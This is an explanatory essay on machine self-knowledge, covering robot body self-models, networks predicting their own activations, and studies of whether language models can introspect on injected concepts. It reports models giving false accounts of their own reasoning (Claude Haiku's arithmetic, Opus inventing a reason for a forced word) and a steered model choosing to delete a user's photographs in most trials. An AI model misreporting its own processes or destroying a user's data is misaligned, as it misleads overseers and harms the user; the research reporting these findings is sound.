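Suppose an agent and its twin are in separate rooms, and each can press a button. The agent considers two possible universes: in the first, each twin has a 90% chance of pressing, and in the second, 10%. It initially considers the two universes equally likely, so it expects its twin to press with a probability of 50%. If the agent presses its own button, the probability of the first universe rises to 90%, and the probability that its twin presses rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An earlier variant, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs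 about the environment, so its estimate for the twin would stay at 50%.

Meulemans and colleagues' central result about prediction is that the agent's forecasts, including those of its own actions, almost certainly come to match what the true universe will do. The result assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gives every possible history at least *C* times its true probability, for some fixed positive number *C*. This assumption holds if the agent's list of possible universes includes the true one with a weight above zero.

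This is a demanding assumption for an agent inside its own world. The true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its list and its weights. Adding the agent's present way of choosing to the list changes its beliefs, and it may then choose in a new way that is not on the list. The list therefore has to be a fixed point, meaning that it includes the way the agent chooses when using that same list. Meulemans and colleagues proved that suitable lists exist, using an idealised oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. When either "yes" or "no" would produce a contradiction, the oracle answers at random.

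Meulemans and colleagues also require the agent to give every action some probability, which prevents the division by zero that occurred in the program with the two bills. They acknowledge that no computer could run their ideal agents, that agents can reliably predict each other only if they all use the same oracle, and that any practical approximation would probably violate the grain of truth. How such an agent could safely change the way it makes decisions also remains an open problem.

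Even the ideal agent would not necessarily know what it runs on. The theory treats two programs as the same universe if they give every history the same probability. So if two chips led to the same actions and percepts, the agent would make the same predictions on either. It would learn about its chip only if the chip affected its behaviour or showed up in its percepts, for instance through a camera pointed at the chip.

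### Robots that learn the shape of their bodies

Engineers usually write a robot's model of its body by hand. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure from how its movements changed its sensor readings. The robot kept 15 competing models of its body, according to Scientific American. If a movement tilted the robot to the left, for example, it discarded the models that had predicted something else and made variations on the rest.

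Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury* describes a robot that went through 15 rounds of moving and revising its model of itself before it tried to walk. By comparison, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006) note in a companion paper that robots without a model of themselves need at least hundreds of interactions to learn a behaviour. The robot's gait was usually ungainly, and the best one resembled an inchworm's. When the researchers removed a leg, the robot built new models and found a way to hobble.

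In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm learn its whole shape. Five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 random positions, taking about eight seconds for each. A neural network then learned to predict how far a given point in space is from the arm's surface when the joints are at given angles. The network takes up only 1.1 megabytes, and its predictions are accurate to about 1% of the size of the workspace.

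The arm can use this model to plan movements without trying them. In 100 simulated tasks, it had to touch a ball without hitting a block. It found 95 paths that the model predicted would be safe, and 92 of them were.

The model can also help diagnose damage. Chen and colleagues unplugged a data cable from one motor, which left that joint stuck at 90 degrees. The program searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's new appearance, and identified the motor as broken because its joint stayed at 90 degrees whatever the command. When they instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the angles matched the commands but the arm's shape did not match the model's prediction, so the program registered a change in the body. After 50 new examples and about eight minutes of training, the model was accurate again.

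The diagnosis identified the right joint but did not mention a cable, because the model represents only the arm's shape. The model also omits the graphics card it runs on, just as Ruth's sense of where her knees are omits the brain that produces it.

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. They compare this to a person learning from a mirror. Their network predicts the arm's silhouette and compares it with the real one. They collected 12,000 small pictures, trained the network on 8,000 and checked it on the rest. The network takes up 333 kilobytes. After they bent part of the arm, the network used new pictures to correct its model.

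The silhouettes came from pictures taken against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) repeated the work with the original data and code, then tested the method in cluttered scenes, adding steps to remove noise and separate the robot from its surroundings.

In all these experiments, the researchers had already determined which object in the pictures was the robot. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid robot works this out itself. It has readings of its 29 joints and the direction it is facing, and its view includes people and other robots. It finds the body whose shape fits its readings, then learns a self-model from pictures of that body. The robot solves a practical version of Cai's problem of which tile is Cai by matching what it sees with data that comes only from its own joints.

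Chen and Tan (2026) point out in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can predict a robot's appearance and still be wrong about its joints. Their method uses pictures to learn what the robot looks like and which parts move together, and a few measured positions of the arm's tip to find the axis each joint turns around. On a real arm with six joints, the model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 millimetres for a calibrated model based on the arm's standard specifications.

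Chen and Tan's model makes explicit the joint geometry that the silhouettes leave implicit, but it doesn't describe the electricity that moves the joints. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that the more independent ways a robot could move, the more it gained from having a self-model instead of learning its behaviour directly (R² = 0.90). The gain comes from better control of movement, which helps to explain why robot self-models concentrate on things that are useful for control, such as joint geometry. This fits Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem.

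### Networks that predict their own activity

Other researchers have trained networks to model what happens inside them. The targets are **activations**, the numbers that an artificial neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs, or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to output the activations of one or more of their own layers. Training reduced a combined error:

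*L* = *w*₁ × (classification error) + *w*₂ × (average squared error in predicting the activations)

The researchers varied *w*₂ to change how much self-prediction mattered, and trained each version ten times. Networks with the extra task generally became simpler by two measures: the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Their accuracy hardly changed, though it rose slightly on the film reviews. But in the two smallest sizes of digit network, a heavy emphasis on self-prediction ruined digit recognition.

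Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network learns to predict itself partly by making itself easier to predict. It can do this because training changes both its activations and its predictions of them. In an extreme case, a network could predict the target activations perfectly by setting them all to zero, but it could then no longer recognise digits. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates this hypothesis and adds that an agent may transfer some of what it learns about itself to predicting other agents.

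It is less clear that these networks learned much about themselves. In the digit networks, the final layer receives the activations it has to output, so it could just copy them. The comparison networks had no extra task, so the results also don't show whether predicting its own activations simplifies a network more than predicting other numbers would.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) used a task that copying can't solve. His system disables or replaces some of its own units, measures how its performance changes, and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. He first tested it on an artificial network that he had designed, where the system had to discover how the network was organised. When the number of experiments on pairs of units rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untried changes fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 over 30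 runs.

Tomaszewski also shuffled the records so that they no longer matched each change with its actual effect. The error was 0.0740 with the shuffled records and 0.0138 with the correct ones, so the system had learned facts about particular units and not just the typical size of an effect. It could identify critical units and pairs of units that could stand in for each other, but it did not reliably find pairs that worked only in combination.

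When the system had to reorganise the network, following its self-model brought it closer to the best available choice than choosing at random did. But a simpler method that just stored the results of past experiments did about as well. On a larger network that classified photographs, Tomaszewski found that the self-model had no advantage over spending the same effort on trying out repairs directly, so even an accurate self-model may not be worth the effort.

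Tomaszewski's system learns what its units do, which comes closer to describing its machinery than a silhouette does. But the units and their activations are part of the program. Like the text of the one-line program that prints itself, they would be almost exactly the same on a different chip, so a model of them doesn't describe the chip.

A machine's self-model can include physical quantities when they affect something the machine has to control. Hu and colleagues plan to add sensors for motor current, because the shape of a flexible robot changes with the load it carries. Such a robot would have a similar reason to monitor its chip if, for example, overheating slowed its reactions. A temperature reading would probably be enough for this, and the self-model would not need to include individual transistors.

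## What language models can report about their internal states

Unlike a robot arm with a self-model, a language model can answer questions about itself in ordinary sentences. It is a neural network that learns to write by predicting large amounts of text, including many descriptions of what people think and feel, so it can describe an inner state convincingly whether or not it has one. This makes its answers hard to interpret. Researchers therefore compare the answers with the model's activations, or change the activations and see whether the answers change too.

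### A wrong account of a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model used two processes at once. One estimated the approximate sum, the other computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

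The model developed its actual method during training, without being taught it, because the method helped it predict text. The school method, by contrast, is described in many textbooks. The model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method. Unlike Ruth, who multiplied aloud, the model produced 95 without writing any steps, so it had none to look back on.

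Statements that a model makes about itself can come from three places:

| Where the statement comes from | Example | What researchers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model learned from | It says that it is a large language model | The statement stays the same when the model's current state changes |
| The model's own earlier output | After several sentences about the sea, it says it seems preoccupied with the sea | Another model that reads the same sentences can reach the same conclusion |
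| The model's activations | It reports an unexpected concept before writing anything about it | The statement changes when researchers change the activations but not the text |

A model's statement about itself can be true whether it comes from what the model has learned or from its activations. A model that correctly says what kind of network it is has learned a fact, as Ruth did in her neuroscience course. The model's account of how it did the sum also came from what it had learned, but was false. Only statements that depend on the model's activations resemble introspection.

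### Setting a state and asking about it

Psychologists can rarely check people's reports about their minds against the mental states themselves. In the stockings experiment, Nisbett and Wilson knew how often people chose each position, but not what had gone on in any one shopper's mind. With a language model, researchers can create an internal state and then ask the model about it, so they know the correct answer in advance.

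A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to it. **Concept injection** means adding a pattern to these activations that stands for a particular concept. To find the pattern for "bread", researchers can record the activations at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average for many other words. Later, while the model is processing text that has nothing to do with bread, they add the pattern:

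*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at the chosen layer, *v* is the pattern for bread, and α sets the strength. Because the text stays the same, any systematic change in the model's answers must come from the added pattern.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude models and set four requirements for an introspective report:

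1. **Accuracy.** The report is true of the model's state.
2. **Grounding.** The report would have been different if the state had been different.
3. **Internality.** The state affects the report from inside the network, and not because the model reads its own earlier output.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely turn the state into words.

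The fourth requirement is the hardest to test. If researchers inject the pattern for "love" into a model and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the injection made that word likely. Lindsey therefore told the models that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether they detected one and, if so, what it was about. The pattern for "love" does not directly make "yes" more likely, so a correct "yes" seems to need an extra step. Lindsey describes this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

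Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. Opus 4.1 could report an injection before it had written anything about the concept, which suggests that it was not inferring the injection from its own words. Injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

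Even at the best setting, the model failed about four times out of five to identify the concept that Lindsey had injected. In one trial that The Decoder describes, it denied detecting anything unusual and then began to describe oceans, the injected concept. Its success also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

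Another experiment resembles the one in which people defended a choice of photograph they had not made. Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unsuitable word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model more often answered that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that injecting the pattern after the word did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey had in effect planted a false record of an intention, which gave the model some grounds for claiming the word but none for the reason it gave.

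### Detecting a change and naming it

An answer such as "Yes, I detect a thought about bread" claims both that a thought is present and that it is about bread, and these two claims seem to have different origins. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Leaving out garbled answers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

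"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear relation to the injected concept. If the models had partial access to that concept, we would expect injecting "bread" to produce guesses like "cake" more often.

Qwen often answered "yes" or "no" with its first word. Its wrong guesses about the concept came about 12 words into the answer, and its right ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped adding the pattern as the answer began, Qwen detected injections nearly as often but mentioned the right concept much less at the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably detect what it is. They think the right name comes later because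 the continuing injection pushes the model towards talking about the concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people notice a result and then supply a plausible explanation.

Some of Qwen's reported detections were probably false. At many of the layers where researchers injected a thought, Qwen was as likely to say they had injected one into a different model as into itself. Even at a layer without this problem, an injection led it to say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections into itself more often than this, so there is still an effect, but it is smaller than the raw detection rates.

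*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how one model, Gemma 3 27B, comes to answer "yes". It describes the model's activity in terms of features, which are recurring patterns extracted with a separately trained tool. Certain features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards "no" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, each respond to a particular kind of change. When an injection activates enough of them, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

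To test this account, the researchers reset the most important gates to their values from a run without an injection. The model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when the researchers began its answer with a claim of detection, it still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. The model therefore detects and names concepts through largely separate mechanisms, as Lederman and Mahowald's results also suggest.

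The gates seem to develop late in training. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, whose makers have published versions from each stage, reliable detection first appeared when training began to use pairs of answers, one better than the other. Nobody had set out to teach the model to detect injections. Macar and colleagues reproduced the effect with several kinds of training data, none of which was essential.

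### Information that does not reach the answer

Some models report no injected concept even though their activations contain clear signs of one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening exchange of a conversation with pre-written wording. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The conversation contained no odd output and the injection had ended, so a correct answer had to draw on activations stored from the first exchange.

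The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But the researchers also used the logit lens, which estimates what a model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. By this estimate, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% near layer 60 of 64, and the last few layers then reduced it sharply. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the final probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

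Other results from the same study make it less clear whether the model already had the answer and only needed encouragement to give it. The document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, and Qwen did best, at 84%, when the question was vague and the document was meaningless filler. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so they may have made the model less certain in general. But that would not explain why Qwen could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, a late layer identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, though it never identified "cats" or "bread".

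*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) found a starker gap. The study used an activation pattern that distinguishes sentences about pain from similar sentences about fear, sadness and other things. The existence of such a pattern does not show that a model can feel pain. Ferrara added the pattern to the activations of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while they carried out neutral tasks, and then asked them what had changed. As a control, the same models also answered after reading the text they had written under the pattern, this time without the pattern in their activations. The comparison distinguishes reports based on a model's activations from inferences based on its output.

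The models almost never reported the pattern. The largest, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials. In the two smaller models, the pattern added essentially nothing to what the text already revealed. Even when the pattern stayed active during the question and answer, at about the strength earlier researchers had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. Yet a simple classifier applied to the activations just before the answer could distinguish pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. The pattern also affected what the models did. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern.

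"Pain" may be a poor name for this pattern. When Ferrara had the models complete sentences beginning "I feel", the pattern made them write words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never words for physical pain, so a model in that state might reasonably not call it pain. But the choice of name can't explain the main result, because the models usually said that nothing had changed.

### An anomaly or a self-report

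*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that none of this evidence establishes introspection in a strong sense. For that, a report must depend on internal states that the input does not reveal, and it must come from a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another of the model's representations. The paper applies these requirements to two kinds of experiment.

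In one kind of experiment, researchers choose a pattern in a model's activations and label sentences by how strongly each one triggers it. They show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Success doesn't necessarily show that the model has access to its activations, because the pattern may match something the model can recognise in the text. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, for example, the pattern distinguished morally acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before deriving the pattern, so that it no longer matched anything obvious in the text, accuracy fell almost to what a model would score by always giving the more common label.

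Another experiment labelled prompts by how strongly a model's activations favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in the prompt. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome". It predicted one set of labels for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. These results show that the original successes did not need introspection, but they do not show that models lack it. A model might have access to some of its states but not to an arbitrary pattern that an experimenter picks, just as a person can report that she is thirsty but not the combined activity of a thousand neurons chosen at random.

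Concept injection is harder to dismiss, because the input stays the same. Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose no intervention.

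Even perfect scores would not satisfy Singh and colleagues' second requirement. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but the rule would not represent a thought as a thought. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient, but do not claim that models cannot introspect.

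In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply that detecting an unusual internal state can be a form of introspection. If Ruth feels dizzy and blames the wine when the cause is a virus, she is wrong about the cause but right that she is dizzy. A prompt about an obsession changes a model's activations, so a model's report that something is unusual is accurate to that extent. Singh and colleagues themselves accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

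Zou and colleagues also designed a task that the model could not solve just by sensing that something was irregular. They marked ten tokens in a fixed text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which one had changed. They read the answer from the first token the model would produce, so it could not infer the answer from its own earlier output.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
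|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These scores are well above the 10% that guessing among the ten positions would give, but the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse on others. Llama also named a position in over a third of the trials without an injection. The researchers traced the scores partly to attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information from one token to another. A small group of heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different token, the models most often named the position that matched that token.

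In November, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a reason to interpret such results cautiously. They changed the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify which one. Early in a model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of this stage of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier did better than chance even on untrained networks with random connection strengths. A strong change to the activations evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that finds it may still have no access to the subtler processes behind its ordinary answers.

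The experiments show that some answers depend on activations in a way that neither the prompt nor the output explains. Whether that counts as introspection depends on what a self-representation requires. Macar and colleagues describe gates that respond to whether the rest of the network is in an unusual state, and the model uses these gates when it answers. If a self-representation requires only a representation that the system uses, as the looser definition holds, that would be enough for a very simple self-model. Singh and colleagues would object that a signal can vary with a state without representing it.

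### Comparing a model with an outsider

Another approach is to test, without altering a model's activations, whether it can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers from the same data. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests that it had privileged access to information about itself. Without this training, most models predicted themselves little better than they predicted others. Only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only slightly.

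*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks each token from the options the model provides. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature had been high or low, and other models judged the same sentence. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The program applies the temperature after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the network can detect it only from its output. The test therefore shows that a correct self-report can be an inference from output, but it provides little evidence about access to activations.

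Later studies have not settled the matter:

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model also learned to predict the other from the same data, and did as well as the model that was predicting itself.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped to predict its later behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. This held even when the other model was stronger.
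- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models were generally better than others at tasks such as predicting a particular word of their own answer. GPT 5.2 could also predict, without reasoning first, how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those later choices than its immediate answers were.

The negative result comes from the stricter comparison, because both models learned from the same evidence about the model they were predicting. In the other two studies, the outside model had no such training. A model may predict itself well merely because it is more like itself than like another company's model.

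Even a real advantage may reveal little about a model's knowledge of its own processes. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's models could have succeeded by simulating their own response to the question. Ruth can predict whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining that she hears it. She has an advantage over a stranger because she can use her own brain to make the prediction, but she learns nothing about how her brain produces laughter. Concept injection avoids this problem, because running the model again on the same text would not reproduce the pattern the researchers added.

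A model's access to its own states is privileged only compared with that of observers who rely on its behaviour. Rubin's and Ferrara's classifiers read the activations directly and identified the models' states better than the models did. Nobody can yet do this with Ruth. Her scan showed less about the name she was looking for than she could have told the technician.

### Training models to report

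Models can report more than they usually do. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when their makers train them to refuse certain requests. When they removed the activity pattern associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false claims rose from none to 7.3%. In another experiment, they used 400 concepts to train one small, constant addition to the model's activations. On 100 concepts held out from training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points and correct naming by about 55, with no false claims. They think the addition mainly made the model more likely to report what its existing mechanisms detected.

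Removing a model's habit of denial is not always enough. One of Ferrara's models had an added component that stopped it from denying feelings, but it still did not name the injected pattern. After Ferrara trained small additions to the two smaller models on correctly labelled examples, those models reported the pattern correctly in every new task. Kamiya's participants likewise needed feedback to learn to recognise their alpha rhythm. The models' skill was narrow, since those trained to report some patterns mostly failed to report others.

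Training can also improve models' reports about the causes of their decisions. Singh and colleagues report that Dillon Plunkett and his co-workers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions. The models then reported those weights accurately, and controls made it unlikely that they had worked them out from the input. The researchers, who included Adam Morris, knew the true weights because they had set them, unlike in Morris's study of people. Plunkett's team noted that the models might have been recalling facts about themselves stored during training rather than observing each decision as it happened.

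It is unclear how far these findings apply to the newest systems. Lindsey ran the Claude experiments before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, and the other injection studies described here used open-weight models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. Outsiders cannot inject anything into a model that a company keeps on its own servers. In Lindsey's tests the two most capable models did best, but among the rest, more capable models were not consistently better, so there is no reliable trend to extend to newer models.

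### How much is invented

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin called self-knowledge "fundamentally confabulatory", and much of what models say about themselves fits that description. Claude Haiku gave a false account of its arithmetic, Opus made up a reason for saying "bread", and Qwen kept guessing "apple". A single answer can also combine an accurate report with a claim that may be confabulated. Lindsey could verify that Opus had detected a concept related to shouting, but not its added claim that the thought was "overly intense".

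This does not support the stronger claim that self-explanation is always partly invented. Zou and colleagues' models answered with a single label, which left no room to embellish, and were often right. Plunkett's models accurately described what had influenced their decisions. Invention seems most common when someone asks for more than the system has detected, such as a name when it has only detected a change, or a method when it has only produced a result. Ericsson and Simon said much the same about people.

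These reports are about activations, which belong to the program, not the chip. The models were not even good at identifying what kind of change researchers had made to the program. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, Qwen did about as well when the researchers wrongly told it in the prompt that they had retrained the network as when they correctly told it that they had changed its activations.

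A model can state which chip it runs on if its prompt contains that information or if it can look it up with a tool. Researchers could test whether it can tell in any other way by moving it between two types of chip without saying so and asking which one it is on. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so its activations would not be identical. A model trained with feedback might conceivably learn to detect the difference, but someone would still have to tell it that the difference came from the chip.
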